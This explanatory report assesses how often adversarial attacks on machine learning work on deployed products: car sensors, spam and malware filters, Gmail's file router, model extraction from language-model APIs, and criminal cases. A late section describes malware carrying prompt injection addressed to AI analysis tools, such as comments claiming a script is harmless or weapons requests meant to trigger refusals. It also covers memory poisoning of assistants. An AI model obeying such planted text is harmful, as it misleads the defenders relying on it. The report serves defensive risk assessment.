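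In a further test, a vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used driving program, failed to detect an obstacle the size of an SUV and crashed into a mock car. The vehicle was driving at 5 km/h on a private road at night, according to Sato and colleagues' project page. The researchers had therefore blinded a sensor at road speed and separately shown that a self-driving vehicle can crash when its sensor is blinded, but they had not caused a crash at road speed. They also had to build most of the equipment themselves, so the attack would get a fairly low feasibility grade even though it works.

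Other laser attacks target the car's estimate of its position, which many self-driving systems make by matching lidar measurements to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports experiments on real vehicles that shifted the estimates of three popular matching programs by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. Such attacks often fail in cities, where there are many distinctive shapes to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) got better results there by changing the false measurements over time. They also found that comparing the lidar estimate with an independent estimate of movement from the vehicle's motion sensors exposed the attack and reduced the error. Many vehicles already have these sensors.

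Some newer attacks have not yet been shown to work on a full-size car. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which a car carries a screen showing computed patterns that make the vehicle behind it follow a route the attacker chose. The physical test used a Donkey Car, a small hobby vehicle, in two indoor settings. Under the four grades of evidence, that counts as success on a research model, even though the test was physical.

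The cheapest attack on lidar may deserve more of a carmaker's attention than the most advanced one. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how flat mirrors can redirect the sensor's beams so that it detects obstacles that aren't there or misses real ones. The researchers tested the effect in controlled experiments and showed that it led Autoware to drive dangerously. A mirror needs no electronics and no knowledge of the sensor's timing, so the attack would score very few points for the equipment or expertise required. A manufacturer could test in an afternoon whether it also works on a production car. If it did, its feasibility grade would have to be high.

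## Whether attacks work against deployed filters and online services

To test an attack on a car, researchers have to print a sign, find a car and drive it past the sign. Someone attacking a spam filter, an antivirus program or an online image service can work from a desk and try again within seconds, if the owner lets outsiders send inputs and see the results. Many owners don't, which rules out many published attacks.

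### How many queries outsiders may send

From April to July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could both get hold of the model and send it inputs, which white-box evasion requires. Black-box evasion, which doesn't require the model itself, was possible in 34.6%. The researchers also asked how many queries an outsider could send and compared the answers with the number needed for published attacks.

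| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

The attacks in most of the evasion papers need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of the systems have a query limit in that range. Most owners allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, so Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are too generous to the attacker.

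The comparison overstates the gap. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 50,000, and about 24% of the systems allow more than 1,000. But most of these attacks could not run on the 52% that allow fewer than 100 queries or none. Even a transfer attack, which needs only one input, is impossible on a system that accepts no inputs from outsiders.

The answers describe the routes that practitioners know about, so the real exposure may be larger. The 34.6% also leaves out dishonest customers, because Grosse and colleagues counted employees and clients separately from outsiders. They found no significant link between how much a respondent knew about security and how much access outsiders had, so an analyst can't assume that a tight limit on access is a security measure that the company will keep.

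The figures also predate the spread of public language-model services, and the researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Companies that sell access to language models let customers send very large numbers of queries, so a survey today would probably find more systems near the bottom of the table.

Some attacks also need fewer queries than they used to. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a method that uses only the label a service returns, not a confidence score. On four commercial image-labelling services, run by Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, it took 10 to 20 queries to get a wrong label, while the strongest earlier method took tens or hundreds. Up to 44% of the systems in the 2023 survey would allow an attack with so few queries.

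A system's owner can still make it hard for an attacker to send 20 queries. Evtimov and colleagues knew every detail of the deployed systems they tested, including the models' parameters, yet attacks seldom succeeded on the first attempt. They suggest that a system should stop answering after several bad inputs in a row. Facebook's layered defences partly rely on this principle, and an attacker would need a supply of new accounts to get around it.

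### An antivirus program that anyone could install

Query limits matter much less for a product that runs on the customer's computer, because anyone who installs it can examine it and test files against it. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian security company Skylight Cyber did this with Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus program that used a neural network to tell malicious programs from harmless ones.

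According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers wanted a product that relied almost entirely on AI, and they chose Cylance's partly because it was easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's, which was harder. The analysis, the attack and the blog post about it took about a week.

Ashkenazy and Zini found that the model relied heavily on pieces of text inside a file and was strongly biased in favour of one computer game. Adding selected text to the end of a malicious program changed the program's score enough for the model to accept it. They reported success with all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and with nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that publishes warnings about software flaws, gives the reported rate as about 85%, while Cylance measured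 50% in its own tests.

The attack needed no gradient and did not change the malicious code. Finding it took skill, but CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) warned that unsophisticated attackers could now apply it to any program they had. Under the car standard's method, the rating for the expertise an attacker needs would have dropped from expert to layman on the day the blog post appeared.

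Ashkenazy and Zini didn't warn Cylance beforehand, because they did not consider the weakness a software vulnerability. Cylance released a patch three days after the post and installed it automatically. The company added checks for tampering, made the model detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center thought the patch would stop the published attack, but wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this on attackers having fooled similar models in other fields, and did not test the patched product.

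Ashkenazy thought the result applied only to products that depend on AI as heavily as Cylance's did. He did not expect Symantec's or Trend Micro's products to be at risk.

### Gmail's file router

An attacker can succeed with only part of a product if its maker has published the right part. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Gmail's defence against malicious attachments in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. The team, most of whom worked at Google, included Nicholas Carlini, who had been urging his colleagues to attack real systems.

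Gmail first checks an attachment for signs of known malware. It then identifies the file type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, since running every scanner on every file would be too slow. One of the programs that identify the type is a neural network called Magika. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so the attackers had white-box access to one part of a closed service.

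The researchers wanted a malicious file to be sent to the wrong scanner, which is easier than fooling the right one. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end, and the researchers used gradients to choose which bytes to change. In a first test on 1,130 files of 113 types, they ignored whether the altered files would still open, and changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time. They then altered only bytes that don't affect what the file does. In seven common formats, including PDF and Word documents, changing 13 bytes was enough for a 90% success rate, and with more changes the attack always worked.

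These results are for the model alone, and the full attack on Gmail took more work. Gmail also checks file extensions. It blocks ".exe" files at once and seems to send ".pdf" files straight to the PDF scanner, so the team removed the extension. They also started with a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise, and altered it to mislead older tools for identifying files. Gmail then delivered it to a second account that the team controlled.

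The file opened normally on one version of Linux. On other systems, an attacker might have to persuade the victim to put the ending back. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but it used one malicious file, so the 90% does not indicate how often such an email would infect somebody.

Even so, the case is good evidence that gradient-based attacks are sometimes worth the trouble. Nasr and colleagues accept that such an attack is rarely the easiest option, but they thought that against Gmail it was better than disguising the malware from a specialised scanner, which normally takes a lot of work.

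Google then tested whether it could protect its publicly downloadable model by training a new copy and keeping it private. The team prepared attacks on one copy and tried them on another, trained in the same way from a different random start. Attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the real model. But an attacker can train many copies and look for a change that fools them all, and this restored most of the success rate. Attackers who trained enough copies could also overcome changes to the private model's design or to which parts of the file it reads.

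Training the model on adversarial examples with changes of up to 15 bytes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%, which would be intolerable for a service that handles billions of emails.

The method Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes with one step of a standard cipher, using a secret key, before the model reads them. An attacker who trained 512 copies of the model with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Replacing the key would mean training the model again.

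The number of extra bytes attackers must change is a poor measure of their effort, as the team acknowledges, because nobody looks at the bytes and a malware author can change 50 as easily as five. Attackers who send many queries to the real model can also do better than those who rely on copies. The defence removes the advantage that attackers got from downloading the published model.

### Antivirus engines the attacker has not studied

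Many published attacks on malware detectors target research models, and a few teams have also tested them on commercial products. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes a method that adds harmless functions to a malicious Windows program, trying many versions and using the detector's score to choose among them. It succeeded 85% to 100% of the time against three research detectors. The team then used four antivirus products, as they stood on 24 April 2026, to scan 5,029 altered programs that were all made to fool two of those detectors. They did the same with programs altered by MalGuise, an older attack.

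| Product | PhantomCall got past it | MalGuise got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Norton | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| Microsoft Defender | 18.3% | 15.8% |
| ClamAV | 74.3% | 74.8% |

ClamAV only compares files with patterns from known malware, and the added code breaks up some of those patterns. The other three also use evidence that the attack doesn't change, such as which Windows functions a program calls. The attackers had no feedback from any of the four, so the test measures only transfer.

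An earlier attack lost less of its effectiveness against commercial products. It got past two research detectors 74% and 98% of the time and commercial products 48% of the time, according to *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025). Results also varied by product in tests on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through about 70 antivirus engines. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that most of the ten leading products resisted the altered malware fairly well, while some of the others let many samples through.

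A criminal needs only one file that works, so a 15% success rate could be enough. If each altered version had an independent 15% chance, an attacker who made ten would have an 80% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The chances are probably not independent. Two different attacks got almost the same results on each product, so success may depend mostly on the original malware, and ten versions of a well-known program might all fail. The test also didn't run the programs, so antivirus software that watches what a program does could still stop some of the files that passed the scan.

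A determined specialist can attack a deployed product directly. In July 2025, Windows Central reported that Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank had spent about three months and $1,500 to $1,600 training a language model to write malware that evades Microsoft Defender for Endpoint. The model succeeded about 8% of the time. The attack took little money but considerable time, which later attackers could save by using the finished tool. Outflank planned to release it at a security conference the following month.

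### A mail filter that gave away its scores

The attack on Proofpoint's email protection, which NIST lists as a success in the field, depended on leaked spam scores. Proofpoint's software wrote the scores into the hidden header of each email, and the researchers used them to train their copy of the model. The public catalogue of software flaws lists the weakness as CVE-2019-20634.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this achieved. The copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a second engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, and Proofpoint changed its spam rules every five minutes. An outsider could see the scores only if the customer's mail server returned undeliverable messages with the header attached. Proofpoint advised customers to reject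 mail to non-existent addresses, which stops those returns, and said they could remove the scores from the header.

Proofpoint has an interest in making the flaw look small, but its argument is specific enough that an analyst can check it against a customer's settings. A customer that relied on the older engine alone and returned undeliverable mail was exposed, while a customer of the same product that followed Proofpoint's advice was much less exposed.

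Proofpoint gave the vulnerability a low severity score, 3.7 out of 10, though the code accompanying the score indicates that a working exploit existed. Proofpoint counted the harm as a small loss of confidential information and did not count the delivery of unwanted email. That choice accounts for much of the low score, so the score should not serve as evidence that the attack was difficult.

### Image attacks on commercial AI models

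Anyone can send an image to a chatbot that accepts pictures and read its answer, but the answer is a few sentences of text, without a score that an attacker could use to guide changes to the image. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes a transfer attack that uses the target's text answers to guide the changes instead. The researchers uploaded altered images to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser pages. All three models described one altered image of a panda as a dog.

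Without such guidance, results vary a lot from model to model. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested an established transfer attack on small commercial models asked to decide whether a picture matched a caption. The attack worked about 69% of the time on two small versions of GPT-4.1, but only 33% and 47% of the time on two small versions of GPT-5. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), attacks transfer less well to commercial models because these differ more from the surrogates. Its researchers therefore prepared their attacks on commercial models using several surrogates at once.

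These experiments show that an outsider can make a commercial model misdescribe a picture. But a wrong description is harmless in most conversations. To rate a product that acts on the model's answers, such as a filter for forbidden images, an analyst would also need to know whether the error gets past the rest of the system, which none of the three tests covers.

### Copying part of a language model

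An outsider can also learn about a model through its public interface. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted exact parameters from OpenAI's models by sending ordinary paid queries. They believe they were the first to do this to a commercial language model.

Their attack depends on the shape of the model's last step. A language model turns a prompt p into a list of h numbers, g(p), and then multiplies this list by a table of parameters W:

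z = W × g(p)

The result z contains a score for each token, meaning each word or piece of a word the model can produce next. There are usually tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand numbers in g(p). Every possible z is therefore a mixture of the same h columns of W. An attacker who collects more than h answers will find that the additional ones are combinations of those already collected. If Q is the table of all the answers,

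rank(Q) ≤ h

where the rank is the number of answers that are not combinations of others. In practice the rank reaches h and stops there, which reveals the model's width. On a public model with a width of 2,048, the rank stopped growing at 2,048. The same calculation also gives W itself, except that it comes multiplied by an unknown table of h × h numbers.

Commercial services don't show users the scores of all tokens. At the time, OpenAI's service showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers could combine these two features to work out the other tokens' scores.

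Finding the width of the smallest model, ada, cost about $1, and copying its last layer cost $4. For one version of the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the width cost $800. The researchers estimated that copying that model's last layer would cost $8,000, but did not do so, to protect OpenAI's model. OpenAI had approved the tests in advance and confirmed that the widths were correct.

The $4 attack used up to 20 million queries. By the standards of the 2023 survey, an attack needing that many would be feasible only against the most open systems, but a service that sells queries cheaply removes that obstacle. The query count is as poor a measure of effort here as it was in the 2021 phishing contest. The effort depends on the price of queries and how quickly the service lets one customer send them.

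OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. The attack costs about a tenth as much when a user can combine the two features, so forbidding the combination makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Carlini and colleagues add that another team found the same weakness at about the same time, which is good evidence that a hostile group could have found it too.

The attacker gets the last layer, which is a small part of the model and doesn't provide a surrogate for preparing other attacks. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers and expected no immediate practical consequences.

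An attacker who wants a surrogate would do better to imitate what the model does. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) does this with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare it with others. The researchers collected embeddings from the paid services of OpenAI and Cohere and used them to train their own models, starting from versions of BERT, a public language model. The copies were accurate and cheap. The paper suggests that an attacker could use such a copy to write passages that rank too high in the original's search results, but this is a prediction that attacks on the copy would transfer to the original. Commercial rivals copy language models in a similar way, for a different purpose.

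### When a laboratory result carries over

An analyst can often judge whether a published attack will work on a product by checking what access outsiders can get. If anyone can download the product or the model inside it, an attacker has the access that white-box papers assume. The attack potential should then include few points for knowledge of the product or for opportunity, whatever the maker keeps secret. Skylight's researchers, for example, needed about a week to discover what Cylance's model relied on.

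Unlimited queries matter less, because they help an attacker only if the answers are informative. Proofpoint's scores made its mail filter easy to copy, even though the product didn't use them directly. Copying the last layer of a language model costs about ten times as much when users can't combine the two features that reveal its token scores. Owners can therefore make many attacks less feasible by returning less detail or limiting the number of attempts. Grosse and colleagues point out that such limits are easy to add, but they are also easy to remove, so anyone whose feasibility rating depends on a limit should say which one.

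A product can also inherit a weakness from the model it was built from. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of respondents said they took models from third parties and trained them further, and only 24.3% said they used no such models. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as a surrogate that is probably closer to the target than any model they could train alone.

No experiment here measured how often attacks still work after this further training, but the tests on Gmail's router give a rough range. Attacks that changed ten bytes worked about 90% of the time on the identical model and 35% of the time on one trained separately. The success rate against a product that its owner trained further from a public model should usually fall between these. Google's researchers also tried to widen the gap between the public and private versions by adjusting the public one until its gradients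 pointed in different directions from the private one's. This helped against an attacker with one copy, but an attacker who made several adjusted versions could largely undo the benefit.

These results concern only the model, and the rest of the product can still stop an attack. The Gmail attackers had the model's exact parameters, but they still had to find a PDF that other scanners missed, remove its file extension and hope that the victim's computer would open it. Those steps take time and skill, and an analyst who used the 90% figure to rate the risk of infection would leave them out.

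The feasibility rating also needs a date, because a patch can lower it from high to low within a week. Cylance released a patch three days after the attack became public, and Google replaced its router before publishing the attack on it. The older Teslas that misread the taped speed sign never got a fix. The Cylance and Google fixes each blocked a particular attack, but others might still work. An analyst who lowers the rating after a patch should estimate how long it would take to find the next bypass. For Cylance, the best available estimate is the week it took to find the first one.

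## What malicious attackers have been observed to do

Researchers carried out the attacks on Cylance, Gmail and the production cars, and published their methods. People who attack machine learning systems for money or advantage rarely publish theirs, so the evidence comes from court cases, security companies, surveys and a few large searches of the internet. No case in that evidence shows an attacker using a model's gradients. But attackers have adopted two other methods that researchers had studied: planting text for a language model to read, and copying a model by sending it large numbers of queries.

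### Which of the well-known cases were crimes

Catalogues of "real-world" attacks mix crimes with research. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) counted an attack as real only if it took place outside academia, against an organisation that did not want it, and with malicious intent. They took most of their cases from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, leaving out those with no other detailed source and those that relied on human effort alone. They then added some well-known papers on attacks claimed to be practical, for a total of eight cases.

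| Case | What kind of event it was |
|---|---|
| Text added to malware so that Cylance accepted it | Disclosure by security researchers |
| Copy of the scoring model behind Proofpoint's spam filter | Disclosure by security researchers |
| Code and training data that a face-recognition company left exposed online | Disclosure by security researchers |
| Copy of a machine-translation service | Academic test |
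| Printed pattern on a hat, meant to defeat face recognition | Academic test |
| Sound that made a voice-identification system accept the wrong speaker | Academic test |
| Tax fraud through a Chinese face-recognition system | Crime |
| Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft's Bing copied its search results | Commercial dispute |

The cases are grouped by the objections that Raff and colleagues raised to each. Only the tax fraud was clearly a crime. Microsoft denied copying in the way Google described. Neither company needed machine learning for its part in the dispute.

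The team chose some of the cases itself, so one crime in eight cannot be read as a rate. It also left out attacks that relied on human effort, which excluded a good deal of malicious behavior, including that of the Twitter users who taught a Microsoft chatbot to post racist remarks. The count does show that a label such as "real-world" is a poor guide to whether anybody meant harm, and this is still true of newer cases. In December 2025 MITRE published a case study of face-swapping software that defeated an identity check. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that the attackers were the red team of iProov, a company that sells identity checks, and that they worked in a test environment.

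Most reports about AI and crime describe criminals who use AI as a tool, and these can be mistaken for evidence of attacks on models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, covers the misuse of Gemini and of other companies' AI products. According to Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), its main message is that criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, reports that some attackers have moved from asking a chatbot for advice to letting AI agents run parts of an attack. This could lower the expertise that many attacks require, including attacks on machine learning.

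### Faces that belong to someone else

In the tax fraud, two people set up a shell company and sent false invoices to supposed customers through an online tax system in Shanghai that verified users' identity by face recognition. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that they bought high-definition photographs on an online black market. They then animated the photographs so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, according to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*. The movements were presumably meant to pass a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. The scheme began in 2018 and ran for less than two years before the authorities prosecuted the pair.

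According to ATLAS, the pair collected $77 million, and AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats this account. The South China Morning Post gives $76.2 million as the value of the invoices. A fraudster does not necessarily earn the full face value of a false invoice, so the pair may have made much less.

AVID files the case under "adversarial example", which is defensible because the fraudsters deliberately altered a picture and the system got it wrong. But nothing in these accounts suggests that they calculated anything from the model. Someone searching the database for adversarial examples will find a fraud worth tens of millions of dollars listed with research on gradients, and could easily conclude that criminals use gradients.

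The same trick has worked on a smaller scale. *The Living Dead* (Wang, 2023), a talk at the security conference Black Hat, mentions two young men who fooled a local bank's face recognition in 2019 and opened 76 fake accounts. Wang also lists black-market prices of $5 for a set of identity photographs, $300 for animation software with tutorial videos, and $250 for a specially prepared device. A complete kit costs about $555, and the tutorials replace much of the expertise, so the attack would score few points for either factor under the car standard's method. MITRE's catalogue also mentions a deepfake tool sold specifically for opening fraudulent accounts.

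An even simpler disguise worked in Wenzhou, where local government employees clocked in for absent colleagues using printed masks of the colleagues' faces. Surveillance cameras caught them, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). People have also tried to get past ID.me with wigs and masks. Attackers clearly have the motive and ability to use such disguises, so the feasibility grade should be high wherever a camera is the only check.

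### Altered pictures in illegal advertising

A search of Chinese social media provides much better evidence about distorted images. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, collected 4,042,698 pictures from popular posts on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, which both ban sexual images, to look for sexual pictures that advertisers had altered to get past automatic filters. The altered pictures carried contact details for sellers of pornography and, less often, drugs or gambling.

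Their software first kept only pictures containing text or a QR code. It then located the people in each picture and examined those regions separately, on the reasoning that an advertiser who disguises everything will attract no customers. Finally, it ran each suspicious picture through four filters, made by Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one missed.

This left 4,353 altered pictures, about one in 930. Of these, 35.6% got past all four filters, and the best filter caught only 39.7%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the alterations worked, because the software had already discarded any picture that all four filters caught.

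| Alteration | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covered parts | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparent layers | 46 | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many advertisers combined alterations. Anyone with ordinary image-editing software can make all of these alterations, and the same is true of the tricks on the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined.

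The advertisers relied on volume. The largest campaign ran from April to July 2018 and involved 1,314 accounts. It used 1,325 pictures, of which 1,238 were versions of a single original, which fits Konstantin Berlin's remark about the resources needed to produce varied attacks. Across the whole collection, Yuan and colleagues identified 377 accounts that the advertisers had hijacked from ordinary users. Hijacked accounts would help them against a defence like Facebook's, which checks whether an account is genuine.

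The team then searched the pictures for adversarial examples of the kind in research papers, with barely visible changes, that beat all four filters. They found none. To check that their software could detect such pictures, they made 200 against Yahoo's filter with a standard gradient-based method. The filter let all 200 through, and their software flagged 196. They concluded that criminals probably rely on a fixed set of distortions.

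Testing the search tool makes this stronger evidence than a search by eye alone. But it rules out only changes that are hard to see, and Gilmer and colleagues had argued that attackers seldom have a reason to hide their changes. Nearly half of the pictures contained visible noise. People can't easily tell by looking whether noise is random or computed, so the first row of the table could include crude gradient-based attacks. That is unlikely for the largest campaign, at least, because it contained hundreds of versions of one original with the usual mixture of blurring, covering and noise.

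### Text written for the model that reads it

Security companies now use language models to help examine suspicious files. A program extracts the text from a file and asks a model whether the file looks malicious. The model receives the question and the file's contents together, so an attacker can put a sentence in the file that the model may treat as an instruction. Malware authors have begun to use this technique, called prompt injection.

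The fullest count is in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), published on 8 October by Cisco's security research group, Talos. It describes four families of malware that contain text addressed to AI tools, with 84 samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest, which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The file begins with a comment telling AI tools that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers. Computers ignore comments when they run a script, so the comment can affect only a person or AI tool that reads the code.

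Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment word for word in nine other scripts, from at least four actors. None of the scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL. The later attackers copied a sentence, which took almost no time or skill. This is the clearest case on record of an attack on AI spreading the way Breier and Hou describe for hardware.

It is less clear whether the sentence works. In Talos's tests, the best of these techniques swung the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Like the figures for stickers and altered malware, this measures success against a model in a laboratory, not the share of victims' defences that failed. The text also has to be readable to affect a model, so a defender can search for it, and a comment addressed to AI tools is a good reason to examine a file more closely. Fetterman advises companies to build their tools so that a model always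 treats text inside a sample as evidence.

A second version of the trick tries to make the model refuse to work. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (1 September 2026) reported a finding by the Slovak security company ESET that a Russia-aligned group had attacked a target in Ukraine with a script containing a request for help with making a nuclear weapon. The group apparently hoped that the request would trigger the model's safety rules and make it stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET, which called the technique GuardBreaker, did not name any product that the text had defeated.

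Criminals had tried something similar in June 2026, when they planted text about biological and nuclear weapons in a group of Python software packages. The security company Socket said this could derail "weak pipelines", meaning tools that pass the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. Here too, the reports show an attempt and a plausible effect but don't identify a defender whose tool failed. The source code of the worm behind these campaigns had leaked by then, which let other groups copy the tactic.

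Not every malware sample comes from a real attack. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the research group of Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples that used AI, and only 12 had turned up on computers that the company's software protects. Most of the rest were proofs of concept, security tests or researchers' submissions. These programs used AI rather than attacking it, but many of Talos's 84 samples could also be proofs of concept, tests or researchers' submissions. The evidence of real use is firmer for FRUITSHELL, which Google had reported in active use, and for GuardBreaker, which ESET linked to a known group and a target. According to Darktrace's *Xillen Stealer updates to version 5 to evade AI detection*, the sellers of a data-stealing program on Telegram advertise "AI evasion" as a feature, though an advertisement shows only what sellers think their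 customers want.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that businesses were also planting instructions in the memories of AI assistants so that the assistants would later favour those businesses in their answers. Few people would call this a crime, but the businesses are manipulating a deployed model against the user's interest.

MITRE's July 2026 catalogue doesn't reflect much of this. MITRE still grades both indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of an assistant's memory as "demonstrated". The GuardBreaker script seems to meet MITRE's test for grading indirect prompt injection as "realized", whether or not the script worked. MITRE does give its top grade to stealing data through an AI agent's tools, but that entry covers tools that were malicious from the start as well as agents misled by planted text. The grade therefore doesn't establish whether attackers have stolen data by planting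 text.

### Copying models by mass querying

In 2023, Raff and colleagues judged model theft "problematically unrealistic". They reasoned that stealing a model takes time and money, that the copy can never be better than the original, and that a thief might as well build a new model. They pointed out that copying a service that translates more than 100 languages would mean repeating the published attack over 5,000 times, once for each pair of languages.

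Developers of large language models have since reported copying on a scale well beyond the published experiments. The copying is done by distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers, which is normal when the other model's owner agrees. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) said in February that Google had identified and disrupted attempts to extract Gemini's abilities without permission. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, one attempt used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and Google's systems countered it automatically. Google Cloud has also said that such attacks are becoming more common and, for now, mostly target the leading AI laboratories.

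The US government made a broader accusation in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used resellers, shared subscriptions and a grey market of intermediaries to hide who was asking and to get around regional restrictions. They write that the extraction greatly shortened development times and cut the cost of training.

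Some of the advisory's details can't be right. It says DeepSeek copied from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those two in August and September 2025. The agencies also have an interest in the success of American companies. Even so, Google's separate reports make it hard to doubt that large-scale copying takes place.

A copy lags behind the original, as Raff and colleagues argued, but a company that is already behind can gain a lot from a cheap copy of a better model, even a partial one. The number of queries needed was also less of an obstacle than it looked. Most companies in the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues would have stopped an outsider long before a published extraction attack was complete, but the campaigns that the agencies describe could use millions of queries because their targets sold answers.

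The six companies copied the models because they wanted a product, and the agencies describe the copying as a breach of the sellers' terms of use. Nobody has reported that any of the companies used its copy as a surrogate for attacking the original. The copying is therefore observed misuse of a model, but it does not prove that criminals prepare attacks this way.

### Sabotaged training data and what practitioners have seen

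The one famous example of malicious tampering with training data is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with the public. In 2016, Twitter users taught it to produce racist messages. They needed no technical access, because anyone who talked to the bot could contribute to its training.

Quieter incidents seldom reach the news, so Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. They describe the survey, which took place a year before the group's survey on access and query limits, in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Of the 139, 24 (17.3%) said they had experienced a circumvention of an AI system, and eight of the 24 had seen more than four. The researchers then read the 24 respondents' written accounts.

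| What the reply described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
| Poisoning of a model | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Only five replies, or 3.6% of everyone surveyed, concerned attacks on machine learning itself, and even these are doubtful. One evasion reply described job applicants who sent in spam to work out the best strategy against a hiring system. The other two evasion replies were about self-driving vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous paths, and the respondents doubted that anybody had caused the errors on purpose. One of the two poisoning replies was vague. The other, which was very specific, described workers at a partner company who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged their work labelling training data.

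That case would be easy to miss in a threat model, because poisoning papers tend to assume an attacker who secretly inserts a few carefully chosen examples. The labellers had legitimate access and an obvious motive, and they could do damage by working badly. Raff and colleagues had mentioned that an attacker could get around their proposed defence by being hired as a labeller, and recommended having several people label the same item.

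Another respondent described users who tested which comments a spam model would block and shared their findings to help others get past it. This is a manual query-based attack. The respondent mentioned it in answer to a different question, so it isn't among the five replies, and there may be more such incidents that respondents did not think of as attacks.

The survey can't reliably show how often attacks happen, because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, and nobody checked the incidents. Anyone who was attacked without noticing would also have reported no attack. The replies are more useful for learning what practitioners run into, which was mostly ordinary security trouble.

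### The search for a computed gradient

Sorted by method, the malicious cases look like this. The last column gives MITRE's July 2026 grade for the closest entry in its catalogue.

| Method | Malicious cases | Evidence of success | MITRE's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise or distortion by hand | Tax fraud, fake bank accounts, printed masks, illegal advertising | Invoices worth $76.2 million; 35.6% of the pictures passed four filters | Realized |
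| Planted text | FRUITSHELL and the scripts that copied its comment, GuardBreaker, Python packages | About 35% in Talos's tests; no product known to have failed | Demonstrated |
| Mass querying | Copying of Gemini and other language models | US agencies report faster and cheaper development | Realized |
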